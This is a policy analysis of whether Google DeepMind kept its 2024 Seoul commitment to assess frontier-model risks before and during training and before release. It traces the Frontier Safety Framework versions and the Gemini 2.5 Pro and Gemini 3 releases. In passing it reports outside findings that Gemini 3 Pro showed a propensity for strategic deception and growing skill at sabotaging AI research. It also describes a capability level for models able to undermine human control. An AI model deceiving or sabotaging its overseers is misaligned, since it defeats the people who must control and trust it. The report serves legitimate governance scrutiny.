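# Did Google DeepMind keep its 2024 Seoul promise to assess AI risks before and during training and before release?

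## What commitment I requires

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary promises about how companies develop and release their most capable AI models. The British and South Korean governments announced them at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed initially. The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine American signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

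No law enforces the promises. Even PauseAI, a campaign group that accuses Google of breaking them, concedes in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that they were "not enforced in any jurisdiction". One duty does have a deadline. Each company agreed to show how it was meeting the commitments by publishing a safety framework, meaning a policy for finding and managing severe risks, before the next summit. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), written shortly before it took place, identifies that summit as the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Four more companies signed later, and in November 2025 eight of the twenty still had no published framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Google was not one of the eight, because Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework in the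 month of the Seoul summit.

Google made the promise. Fortune (2025) describes Google DeepMind as the division that develops the company's Gemini models, so most of the work of keeping the promise falls to DeepMind.

### The duty to assess

Commitment I is a three-sentence paragraph in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the official text. Its main requirement is that signatories assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system". This requirement is unqualified, so a company that assesses a frontier model's risks only after deploying it has broken the promise, even if the assessment is good and published quickly.

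The same sentence also calls for assessment "as appropriate, before and during training", which gives the company a good deal of discretion. The more sensible reading is that the company decides how much to do at each stage according to the model. It might do very little for a small update to a model it has already tested, and a lot for a training run far larger than any before. The reading most generous to the company would let it decide that neither stage calls for any assessment and skip both, but that is hard to square with "across the AI lifecycle", which would then mean no more than "before deployment". Even on the more sensible reading, an outsider could hardly prove a breach from one skipped stage.

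The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of safety practices published just before the Bletchley summit, was firmer. It recommended that companies assess a new model's risks before developing it, before deploying it, and "as appropriate throughout the life cycle". The Seoul text applies "as appropriate" to the assessment before development, whereas the earlier text applies it only to assessments throughout the life cycle.

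The 2023 menu is a useful guide to what assessment at each stage involves, though it was not binding and the government stressed that it was not mandating any particular combination of practices. Before training, a company tests earlier or similar models to see how dangerous abilities grow with model size, and uses the results to judge the risk of the new model. During training, the company tests the unfinished model at checkpoints chosen in advance to find out where the company's predictions were wrong. It can then pause or change the run. When training ends, it tests the finished model much more heavily, in proportion to the risk of the planned release. It continues testing at intervals after release, because a major update can make the old results obsolete.

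The worry about an unreleased model is mostly that it could be stolen or leaked. Someone who steals a dangerous model can use it whether or not the company ever releases it. METR, a nonprofit that studies how to test AI models for severe risks, makes this point in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison of company frameworks that it has since updated.

The European Union's later Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR excerpts, sets a more checkable duty than "as appropriate". It has companies run light evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that can be based on time, training compute or stage of development. It also requires a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market. With defined trigger points, an outsider who sees the company's records can tell whether it missed one, which isn't possible with the Seoul text's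 "as appropriate".

It also leaves "deploying" undefined. Any ordinary meaning covers a model that the public can use, whatever the company calls the release. Whether the term covers use inside the company is less clear. The UK government treated internal use as small-scale deployment in its 2023 menu, and California's Senate Bill 53, a later law on frontier AI, expressly covers extensive internal use. If commitment I covers internal use too, the company has to assess the model before its own engineers start relying on it, which could be well before launch. The signatories define "frontier AI" more clearly, as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company can release a small, weak model without triggering the commitment.

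### What an assessment should take into account

Commitment I also describes what an assessment should cover, but here it uses "should" rather than the stronger "will". The company should consider what the model can do, the context in which it develops and deploys the model, and how well its safeguards reduce the risks of foreseeable use and misuse.

Under commitment I, a risk assessment has to cover how a model is released and the "efficacy" of its safeguards, as well as its test scores. A model that can find security holes in software poses less risk behind a monitored chat service than as a download. Once people can download it, they can strip out the safeguards, and the company cannot recall it. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it only learns how well that safeguard works by having people try to get round it.

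Finally, companies should consider results from "internal and external evaluations as appropriate". External evaluations are tests by people outside the company. The text's examples are independent third-party evaluators, home governments, and other bodies those governments deem appropriate. This is the weakest part of commitment I, because companies must consider outside results where appropriate but have no express duty to seek them. The UK government had set out a much more demanding approach in 2023, and commitment I includes none of it. The government called outside testing particularly important before deployment, because the results can inform decisions that the company cannot reverse. It also wanted evaluators to have enough time, the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen material), and access to versions without safety mitigations.

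In the preamble to the eight commitments, signatories affirm that they will carry out "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats. Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find out how someone could misuse it. The pledge isn't qualified by "as appropriate", so a company that let no outsiders test its models would have to explain how it kept this pledge. But the preamble doesn't say when the red-teaming must happen, so outside red-teaming after release would arguably satisfy it.

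### Google's home government

The signatories define a home government as that of "the country in which the organisation is headquartered". Google has its headquarters in California, so its home government is that of the United States. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, as TIME noted in 2025, and the best-known government tester of AI models is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). This matters because AISI's role became an issue in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose release led 60 British lawmakers to accuse the company of breaking its Seoul promises (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

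Britain is the home government if Google DeepMind signed in its own right. The UK government's press release supports that reading, since it listed the signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind", and so does the company's statement of support, which came from Google DeepMind's general counsel, Tom Lue. But the commitments themselves name the signatory only as "Google", and that text should carry more weight than a press release about it.

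American practice fits this reading. On 5 May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, announced an agreement with Google DeepMind that covers evaluations before release. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, includes Google DeepMind among "leading U.S. AI labs".

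Commitment I does not plainly require Google to give its models to AISI. Testing by AISI would count as an external evaluation, either because AISI is an independent third party or because the US government deemed it appropriate. But Google could also meet this part of the promise with results from CAISI or a specialist firm. If AISI did not test a model before release, that is some evidence about how seriously Google took outside evaluation, but it does not settle whether Google broke commitment I.

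### Where commitment I stops

The other commitments cover much of what people expect from a safety promise. Under commitment II, companies set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and check how close their models are to reaching those thresholds. Under III, they explain which safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds. Under IV, they set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying it. Under VII, they are publicly transparent about how they carry out the earlier commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Under VIII, they explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks.

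Suppose a company's own staff spend February testing a finished frontier model for severe risks. They examine its capabilities, the planned release and the strength of the safeguards, and conclude that the risk is acceptable. The company releases the model on 1 March and publishes the results on 1 April. No outsider has tested the model, and the published results do not mention outsiders.

The company kept the unqualified part of commitment I by assessing the risks before deployment. Whether it did what was appropriate before and during training depends on facts that the example leaves out. The lack of outside results makes it doubtful that the company kept the last part of commitment I, though it could argue that outside testing was not appropriate for this model. The month's delay falls under commitment VII, which sets no deadline, so the delay is poor transparency but perhaps not a breach.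 The company's case is weakest on commitment VIII. Because that commitment includes the words "if at all", the company could have kept it by stating that no outsider took part, but it made no statement.

PauseAI made a similar distinction in its complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the company broke the "spirit" of commitment I by reporting late and by not mentioning external testing in its first report, and "explicitly" broke commitment VIII by saying nothing about government involvement. The argument about spirit is partly persuasive, because an assessment that nobody can see gives the public little reason to trust a release, and public trust was a major aim of the summit. But the signatories made a separate promise about transparency in commitment VII, which would be largely redundant if commitment I already required prompt publication. Late publication alone therefore does not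 break the wording of commitment I.

A company could release a model on 1 March, start testing it on 2 March and publish every result the same day. It would be open about its results but would still have broken commitment I, which requires companies to assess risks before release.

### Four questions to ask of a model

For any particular frontier model, commitment I comes down to four questions:

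- Did the company assess the risks before training?
- Did it assess them during training?
- Did it assess them before deployment?
- Did it consider results from outside evaluators?

Google DeepMind breached the commitment if it clearly did not assess a model's risks before deploying it. The commitment requires assessments before and during training only "as appropriate", so the company needs a reason for skipping either of those.

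Each question can also be about policy, practice or verification, which are easy to confuse. A company may have a written policy of testing models during training and then skip the tests when a launch is running late. It may also run every test and publish nothing, in which case it has kept its promise but outsiders can't verify that. A good framework is evidence about a company's policy, but much weaker evidence about what happened to a given model in the weeks before release.

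Vague policies make verification even harder. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a SaferAI study of twelve company frameworks, found their commitments too vague for outsiders to determine easily whether companies had kept them. For example, if a company writes only that it aims to test its models regularly, almost any record of testing would satisfy that commitment.

The Seoul commitments also came without an auditor. Independent audits are a focus of a newer voluntary pledge that Google and five other companies made to the White House in September 2026, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. To check the Seoul promise, outsiders mostly have to rely on what Google publishes, what its staff tell reporters, and what outside testers disclose. If none of this includes information about a stage of testing,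 the gap counts against Google under the transparency commitment but leaves open whether Google kept commitment I.

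## What Google DeepMind's framework says it does at each stage

Google DeepMind has published four versions of the Frontier Safety Framework, with these dates on its website: 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025) and 3.1 (17 April 2026). Version 2.0 came out six days before the Paris summit opened, so it was in force at the Seoul deadline. Version 3.1 is current. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it was still the newest on the company's list in late September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, still uses the Tracked Capability Levels that version 3.1 introduced.

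The framework covers only the most serious risks. Google handles the rest under its AI Principles and other safety practices. Google may still assess a model at stages for which the framework has no assessment rule, but it hasn't promised to in this document.

### From a type of harm to a release decision

Google DeepMind starts by choosing which types of harm to look for. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category of machine learning R&D and misalignment. The framework includes machine learning R&D because a model that speeds up AI research could help whoever controls it build other dangerous models. The main worry about misalignment is that a model might undermine human control.

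For each type of harm, staff work out the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe damage. They then define Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), each of which is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause that damage.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets a numerical threshold for cyber uplift level 1, for example. A model reaches this critical capability level (CCL) if it can "significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks" and cut the attackers' overall costs or resources by a factor of ten or more, compared with using 2024 AI tools. High-impact attacks include stealing sensitive information from well-defended organisations and causing large-scale effects on critical national infrastructure. If a high-impact attack would cost a group $1 million with 2024 tools, a model that let the group do it for $100,000 would reach the level.

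The framework also recommends a level of security against model theft for each CCL. For Cyber uplift level 1, version 2.0 recommended level 2 on a scale from the research institute RAND. Google DeepMind reasoned that defenders might also improve as AI improved, so the harm from a theft was too uncertain to justify stricter security, which would slow innovation more.

Google DeepMind rewrote this CCL in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). A model now reaches the CCL if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The new baseline is more cautious, because help that attackers could already get from 2024 tools now counts. But the company dropped the tenfold figure and gives no number for "severe", so an outsider would find it harder to tell whether a model has reached the CCL.

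Staff run early warning evaluations, which test for specific dangerous abilities, to find out how close a model is to a CCL. They give the model scaffolding, meaning software that helps it use tools and work through long tasks, because people will do the same once they have access to the model. They compare the results with an alert threshold set a little below the CCL. If the company plans to test again in six months, the threshold has to be low enough that a model just under it is unlikely to reach the CCL before then.

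When a model crosses an alert threshold, staff analyse how close it is to the CCL and draw up a response plan. Most plans involve tighter security and deployment safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how people use it. If the model has reached the CCL, staff also write a safety case, a checkable argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Under version 3.1, the company releases such a model externally only after an internal governance body accepts the remaining risk.

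Earlier versions of the framework were more explicit about pausing. Version 1.0 said that if a model reached the threshold before the right safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add other protocols to keep the model from reaching a CCL unprotected. Version 2.0 said a response plan "may involve" a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention pausing development in their response plans.

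Version 3.1 also added two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that is "significant but not severe". A model at a TCL is already dangerous enough for the company to assess the remaining risk and apply proportionate safeguards, whereas an alert threshold only warns that a CCL may be near. One TCL covers CBRN attacks. The other covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that the company "cannot rule out" them significantly undermining human control.

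Version 2.0 had a CCL with almost the same definition as this second TCL. In version 3.0 the company kept it only as an illustration, with no criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 downgrades it to a TCL but sets a firmer procedure for it, including periodic risk assessments that consider high-risk use inside Google. It remains unclear how staff would decide that a model has reached it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 analysis by a team member at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, calls the definition "notably vague" and arguably the most important one to get right.

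### The sixfold testing interval

A model that reaches no CCL or TCL counts as acceptable for further development and deployment, so the timing of the company's tests matters a lot. In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind wrote that it was "aiming to evaluate" its models every time their effective compute rose sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. Albergotti (2024) presented this aim as a firm plan in Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, reporting that the models "will be reevaluated" at those intervals.

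Effective compute is a measure of a model's performance that combines its size, the amount of training data, computing power and progress in algorithms. It relies on scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model improves as these inputs grow. A company that doubles its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient raises effective compute roughly sixfold. Google DeepMind roughly estimates that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

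If a new model is trained with 36 times the effective compute of the last one tested, the company should test twice, once at 6 times the old level and again at 36 times, because 36 = 6 × 6. The new model reaches the first of these points at about a sixth of its final effective compute. Testing only the finished model would miss the first test, so the company has to test an unfinished checkpoint or build and test a mid-sized model first.

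The missed round matters because the company planned to set its tests to give a warning before a model came within a sixfold rise in effective compute of a CCL. Suppose a CCL lies at 10 times the old model's effective compute. The old model's tests may show nothing worrying, because the CCL is more than a sixfold rise away. At 6 times the old level, the CCL is only a further 1.7-fold rise away, so the tests give a warning and the company has time to prepare. A company that skipped this round would learn of the danger at 36 times the old level, long after the model had passed the CCL.

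Google DeepMind dropped both the sixfold figure and the three-month interval in version 2.0, and neither has returned.

| Version | When the company tests | Before external release | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | "Aiming" for every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | No general rule | Will "explore" how to involve them |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | "Intend" to test the most powerful models "regularly" | Review of the safety case if the model has reached a CCL | "May use" them if their expertise is needed |
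| 3.0 (September 2025) | At first external release, then after a meaningful gain in capability | Risk assessment "for" the first external release | External evaluations "as appropriate" |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Before first external release, then after a gain that could undermine the earlier risk judgement | Capability assessment "prior to" the first external release, except low-risk releases | External evaluations "as appropriate" |

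There is a decent case for dropping the number. Fine-tuning and better scaffolding can make a model much more capable without much extra computing power, so a rule based on performance may catch changes that a compute rule would miss. But the sixfold rule was much easier to check than "regularly" because it set a defined trigger.

The rule for updated models has also become narrower. Version 3.0 required a further risk assessment if a model had a meaningful new capability or a material increase in performance. Version 3.1 requires one only if the company also believes the change could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. This avoids repeating expensive tests for harmless improvements, but it means the company judges the risk before deciding whether to assess it fully.

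### Before and during training

No version clearly requires an assessment before training starts. In version 2.0, which came closest, the company wrote that it intended to evaluate models that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities and, "where appropriate", to assess the likely capabilities and risks "before and during training". This passage, which the company dropped in version 3.0, is very close to the wording of commitment I and about as easy to satisfy.

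Version 1.0 included a rough forecast of risk before training, though the company did not describe it that way. If the tests worked as planned and gave no warning, the company had some evidence that a training run using up to six times as much effective compute would not take a model past a CCL. Without a fixed interval between tests, an outsider cannot tell how large a run the last test covers.

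Google DeepMind described testing during training as an aim in version 1.0 and an intention in version 2.0. Version 3.1 describes it more as standing practice, with the risk management process running "as appropriate" throughout development, on various checkpoints. The most specific rule applies after a completed post-training run, which refines a model after its main training. Staff then check whether the new checkpoint is materially more capable than the last one fully assessed, and they "may" add lighter early warning evaluations. In the current version, the company does not promise to test a model partway through the main training run, when it could still change or stop the run.

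### Before release and before internal use

In version 2.0, which was in force at the Paris deadline, Google promised a review before release only for models that had reached a CCL. It did not promise to test every new frontier model before releasing it. Google could fairly argue that it has to test a model to know whether it has reached a CCL, but nothing in the text ruled out inferring from an earlier model's tests that a slightly better model was still well below every CCL.

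The review in version 2.0 also applied only to "general availability" deployment, which the company defined as public deployment for production use, without significant restrictions on users or uses. Under that definition, a company could release a model to the public as an experiment and leave the formal review for later. Commitment I makes no exception for experimental releases. Version 3.0 extended the review to external deployments in general.

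Version 3.1 has the clearest rule. The company conducts a critical capability assessment, which includes the early warning evaluations, "prior to the first external deployment" of a new frontier model. A footnote allows the company to skip this assessment for low-risk releases, such as giving access to a small number of trusted testers, but the governance body must find that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a CCL or TCL. This exception seems compatible with commitment I, because the company still has to consider the risk before release and allow for the possibility that the model is dangerous.

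The company has extended its reviews to some internal use. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that version 3.0 would require safety case reviews before large-scale internal deployment of models that had reached a machine learning R&D CCL. Version 3.1 instead applies the requirement to "high-risk" internal deployments, such as using a model to automate AI research or build internal security infrastructure. Version 3.1 also covers models at the stealth and situational awareness TCL. Judging deployments by risk rather than scale is probably an improvement, since a few staff using a model on critical systems could pose more risk than thousands using it to draft emails.

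For misuse risks such as cyber attacks, the company requires no such review before internal use. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with insiders.

External release still triggers the full capability assessment, so staff could use a new model internally for months before that assessment. The review of high-risk internal use applies only to a model that has reached a relevant CCL or TCL. A model reaches the CCL for machine learning R&D acceleration only if it "has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially, so the company cannot confirm that a model is at this level until staff have already relied on it. Version 2.0 also covered models that "can" be used this way. If commitment I covers internal deployment, the weakest part of the current framework is its treatment of internal use.

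### Outside evaluators and internal reviewers

No version of the framework requires outside testing of every frontier model. In version 2.0, the company wrote that it "may use" external evaluators if it needed their expertise for additional evidence of how close a model was to a CCL. Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, it includes external evaluations "as appropriate" and "may" engage governments and other outside bodies. The GovAI analysis criticizes version 3.1 for not specifying when outside experts take part, what role they play or what information they receive.

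Google gave more detail in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, published on 18 April 2025 under a voluntary reporting scheme that the OECD runs for the G7 initiative. The report states that independent external groups evaluate Google's frontier models "where appropriate". These groups design their own tests and report the results to the internal team and governance bodies. For Gemini 1.5, they included subject experts and a government body. Some worked on the tests full time and others one or two days a week.

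That is good evidence that Google had a working method for outside testing of at least one earlier model, but it doesn't commit Google to using that method for the next one.

The filing also partly fills the gap in version 2.0 about testing before release. In it, Google says the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance body, reviews early ethics and safety assessments while a model is in development. The council then reviews later test results, and its decisions "inform releases". Google told the OECD that it had a process for assessing models both during development and before release, but it did not promise to complete the full set of early warning evaluations before every release.

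Version 2.0 named this council and two others that might approve response plans. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 refer only to the "appropriate governance function". Version 3.1 adds a short section on governance, but the GovAI analysis points out that readers still cannot tell who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. In August 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT reported that about 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would move from Google DeepMind to the Google unit that handles public policy and government relations (Darth Sahara, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, 2026). Outsiders cannot judge how the move will affect the assessments without knowing who has the final say over a release.

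### Was the framework too weak?

Within days of version 1.0, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) published the best-known early criticism, *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, arguing that the document contained plans but no commitments. Google DeepMind often wrote "aim" but never "commit". The company also had no rule linking particular test results to particular safeguards, no external evaluations and no promise to publish results. Stein-Perlman thought the testing plans seemed reasonable, but argued that the company deserved little credit for plans it had not committed to.

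A senior Google DeepMind employee replied in the comments that the company preferred to try the framework first, because the science was young and best practices would change. The company was already testing without a formal commitment, as its published results for Gemini 1.5 showed. The employee also clarified that the three-month testing interval continued after deployment, and that "deployment" meant external deployment unless the document stated otherwise.

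This defence is reasonable for a first draft, because a company that commits to a bad test may end up running it long after better ones exist. It was weaker by February 2025, when the Seoul deadline arrived and the company replaced "aiming" for a specific interval with "intend" and "regularly".

Later versions addressed other parts of the criticism. Version 2.0 linked each misuse CCL to a recommended security level and set out one review process for all models that reached a misuse CCL. Version 3.0 extended the framework to some internal deployments, and version 3.1 has the clearest statement about testing before release. The company now reviews its own adherence to the framework at least once a year, though it doesn't promise to publish the findings. Stein-Perlman's criticism was largely right about version 1.0 but is much less fair to version 3.1, except on outside scrutiny.

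### The clause about other companies

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, objected that a different passage, in version 2.0, made Google DeepMind's safety policy conditional on what its competitors did. The passage said that "our adoption of the protocols described in this Framework may depend" on whether other organisations in the field adopted similar ones. Such a conditional promise gives the public little assurance, because some competitor will nearly always be doing less.

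The best reply is that the passage is mainly about mitigations. Just before the clause, the company argues that some safeguards do much less good unless everyone uses them. The public gains little from Google spending heavily to prevent the theft of a dangerous model if thieves can steal an equally capable one from a less careful company.

That argument doesn't work for assessment, because Google learns just as much from testing its own model whether or not its competitors test theirs. But the clause refers to "protocols", a word the company also used for its methods of detecting dangerous capabilities. Read literally, the clause would have let Google drop the tests as well as the safeguards, though the surrounding sentences suggest the company didn't mean this.

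Google DeepMind removed the clause in version 3.0, more than seven months after the Paris deadline. It kept a milder statement that safeguards work best when the whole industry adopts them. When the company decides whether its safeguards against misuse are good enough, it may still consider whether similarly capable models with weaker safeguards are already available to the public. That affects how much risk Google accepts after assessing a model, but it gives Google no reason to skip the assessment. Commitment I has no exception for what other companies do.

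## What happened when models were released

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, seven weeks after it published version 2.0 of the framework. The company called the release "experimental" and published no safety results with it. Most of the case against Google concerns this model, and the dispute has lasted because Google has disclosed little about what it did before the release.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro from March to August 2025

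Although Google labeled the model "experimental", TIME reported that within days the company had rolled it out to its hundreds of millions of free users. Google explained on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes the spokesperson as listing "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". The statement did not address Fortune's questions about whether AISI or its American counterpart had tested the model. A day later Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model moved from an experimental release to a production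 launch.

Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said nothing about dangerous capabilities except that a further report was "coming soon". PauseAI points out that the card also did not mention outside testing.

Google published the dangerous-capability results on 28 April, 34 days after the release, in a 17-page version of the card. It had found that the model reached no CCL but did reach the alert threshold for cyber uplift level 1. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), an updated version from 9 May, reports that the March model solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges on a broad hacking benchmark, and 2 of 5 challenges that test whether a model can pursue a goal without raising suspicion. In response to the cyber result, Google planned to test more often and speed up its work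 on safeguards.

The card also referred to "third party external testers" without naming them. Google published a longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), in June. According to PauseAI, none of the reports from April to June named the testers or stated whether governments had taken part.

PauseAI UK called a protest for 30 June in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, then organised the open letter of 29 August. Sixty British parliamentarians signed it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", Nolan reports. They asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to disclose the names of its outside testers and the exact dates of testing.

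Google replied that it was fulfilling its Seoul commitments and that AISI and other third parties had checked Gemini 2.5. It told TIME for the first time that these other parties included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google said it had shared the model with AISI only after releasing it on 25 March. TIME does not report when the other three got access.

### Did Google assess the risks before release?

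On commitment I, PauseAI accuses Google only of violating the commitment's spirit. In an online debate that followed, some defenders of PauseAI's letter went further, arguing that the delay mattered mainly as a sign that Google had not tested the model thoroughly before releasing it.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who had criticised the first version of the framework, was unconvinced by the letter. Stein-Perlman argued that whether Google broke commitment I depends on what "assess the risks" means and on facts about the testing, and that Meta and xAI were doing far worse at publishing results. After another participant pointed to PauseAI's full analysis, Stein-Perlman accepted that Google had not, on balance, fully complied with the Seoul commitments for Gemini 2.5, but didn't think these particular promises mattered much.

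TIME notes that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, and that OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. These comparisons are a reason not to single out Google for blame, but they don't affect whether Google kept its own promise.

A late report is weak evidence of late testing. A company can finish its tests and then spend weeks writing them up and getting approval to publish, and Doshi had given a reason for waiting that was unrelated to unfinished tests. Google did publish quickly in May, when it updated Gemini 2.5 Pro. It repeated some of the cyber tests and had the results in the model card by 9 May, three days after the date in the new version's name. But that was a much smaller job than the April report, so it is only weak evidence that Google could have published the April report sooner.

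In Google's statement, the spokesperson named development evaluations and assurance evaluations. Google describes development evaluations in the model card as checks on the model's progress and performance during and after training. People outside the development team run the assurance evaluations, which mainly test whether the model breaks Google's content policies on topics such as child safety, hate speech and dangerous advice. Google's Responsibility and Safety Council used the assurance results to make release decisions.

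Google lists its CCL tests separately, as done "in addition". None of its public statements about Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly places those tests before 25 March. Google may well have run them by then, since Doshi spoke of safety tests in general. But the tests that Google has specifically dated to before the release check for abusive or harmful chatbot answers, which are only part of the concern about frontier models.

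Google had another basis for judging severe risks. It wrote in the card that the Gemini 2.0 results had already made it fairly confident that the next model would stay below every CCL. Google designs its alert thresholds to support such predictions, and this one was correct.

Stein-Perlman's question here is whether such a prediction counts as assessing the risks of Gemini 2.5. It is some kind of assessment, and it would probably be enough for a minor update, but it seems thin for the most capable model Google had released. Google could not tell from a prediction that the model would stay below the CCL whether the model had crossed the alert threshold. If Google ran the cyber tests only after 25 March, hundreds of millions of people had access to the model before the company knew it had crossed that threshold.

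Google very probably assessed some of the risks before release, so it is hard to show that it broke commitment I outright. It is not known whether Google tested this model for severe risks before release. Google could settle this by publishing the test dates.

Commitment I applied to the release despite its "experimental" label, because the commitment covers deployment of any kind. The letter's signatories likewise argued that the label "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations". Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared the release to a carmaker asking the public to report back when the brakes fail.

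### Did anyone outside Google test it first?

In the same debate, one participant reasoned that if AISI did not have the model before release, probably no other outsider did. That is plausible but not certain, because Google can hire a specialist firm on its own timetable without involving any government, and it had already used independent testers for Gemini 1.5.

Google's choice of what to disclose is better evidence. By August 2025 the company faced a public accusation from 60 parliamentarians. It named three outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and admitted that AISI's access came late. If any of the three had tested the model before 25 March, the obvious reply would have been to say so. Outside testing before release therefore looks unlikely, though Google has not ruled it out.

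The timing matters because the outside testers did some work that Google did not. Google's experts judged the model's answers to open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google did not do this for chemical risks and pointed out that its outside testers covered chemistry. If those testers started after the release, the public had the model before any expert had judged its open-ended answers about chemical weapons.

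AISI's late access is a weaker point against Google under commitment I than the letter suggests. Google's home government is the US government, and the commitment requires companies to consider outside results only "as appropriate". Google has not disclosed whether the US institute had the model before release. Still, a test that starts after release cannot inform the decision to release. Nolan and Kahn report that Google had given AISI access to earlier generations of Gemini, so Google could hardly claim that it had no working relationship with AISI.

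### The Gemini 3 models

Google handled its next major release better. The table covers the releases that shed most light on commitment I.

| Model | Public release | Safety results | Outside testing | Government access before public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 28 April 2025: cyber alert threshold reached, no CCL | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis; dates undisclosed | AISI only afterwards; US undisclosed |
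| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | November 2025: cyber alert threshold reached, no CCL | Independent groups, on an earlier version | AISI, according to Google |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | August 2026: cyber and CBRN alert thresholds reached, no TCL or CCL | None mentioned in the model card | None mentioned in the model card |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | October 2026 | Independent testers for CBRN, cyber and manipulation | US government |

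Google published the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and a separate safety report, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), in the month it released the model. The safety report shows that the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges on the benchmark Google had been using, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models.

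Gemini 3 Pro's benchmark result put it above the alert threshold and made the benchmark nearly useless for measuring stronger models. Google therefore tested the model on 13 new challenges that simulate whole attacks, from scouting a network to breaking into it in several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google called these results preliminary, but relied heavily on them in finding that the model was below the cyber CCL.

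The outside testing is much better documented than it was for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Independent groups designed their own tests and found, among other things, that the model had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". They also found that it was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though it did not consistently manage complex sabotage. Google's experts agreed that neither finding pointed to a likely catastrophe.

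Google wrote that the outside findings "informed the CCL determination", and it relied on that determination when it judged the model acceptable to deploy. This is good evidence that Google considered outside results before release, as called for in the last part of commitment I. The report does not name the testers, but in its launch announcement Google credited Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode with independent assessments and said it had given early access to bodies such as AISI.

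The outside groups tested "a similar earlier version" of the model, and Google also ran its full set of CBRN tests on an earlier version. Google then used general capability tests to check that the final version was not materially more capable, and ran a few extra CBRN tests as a precaution. Some approach like this is unavoidable, because a model keeps changing until shortly before launch and some tests are slow; the manipulation study alone involved 610 people. But it means outsiders must rely on Google's judgement that the earlier version was close enough to the final one.

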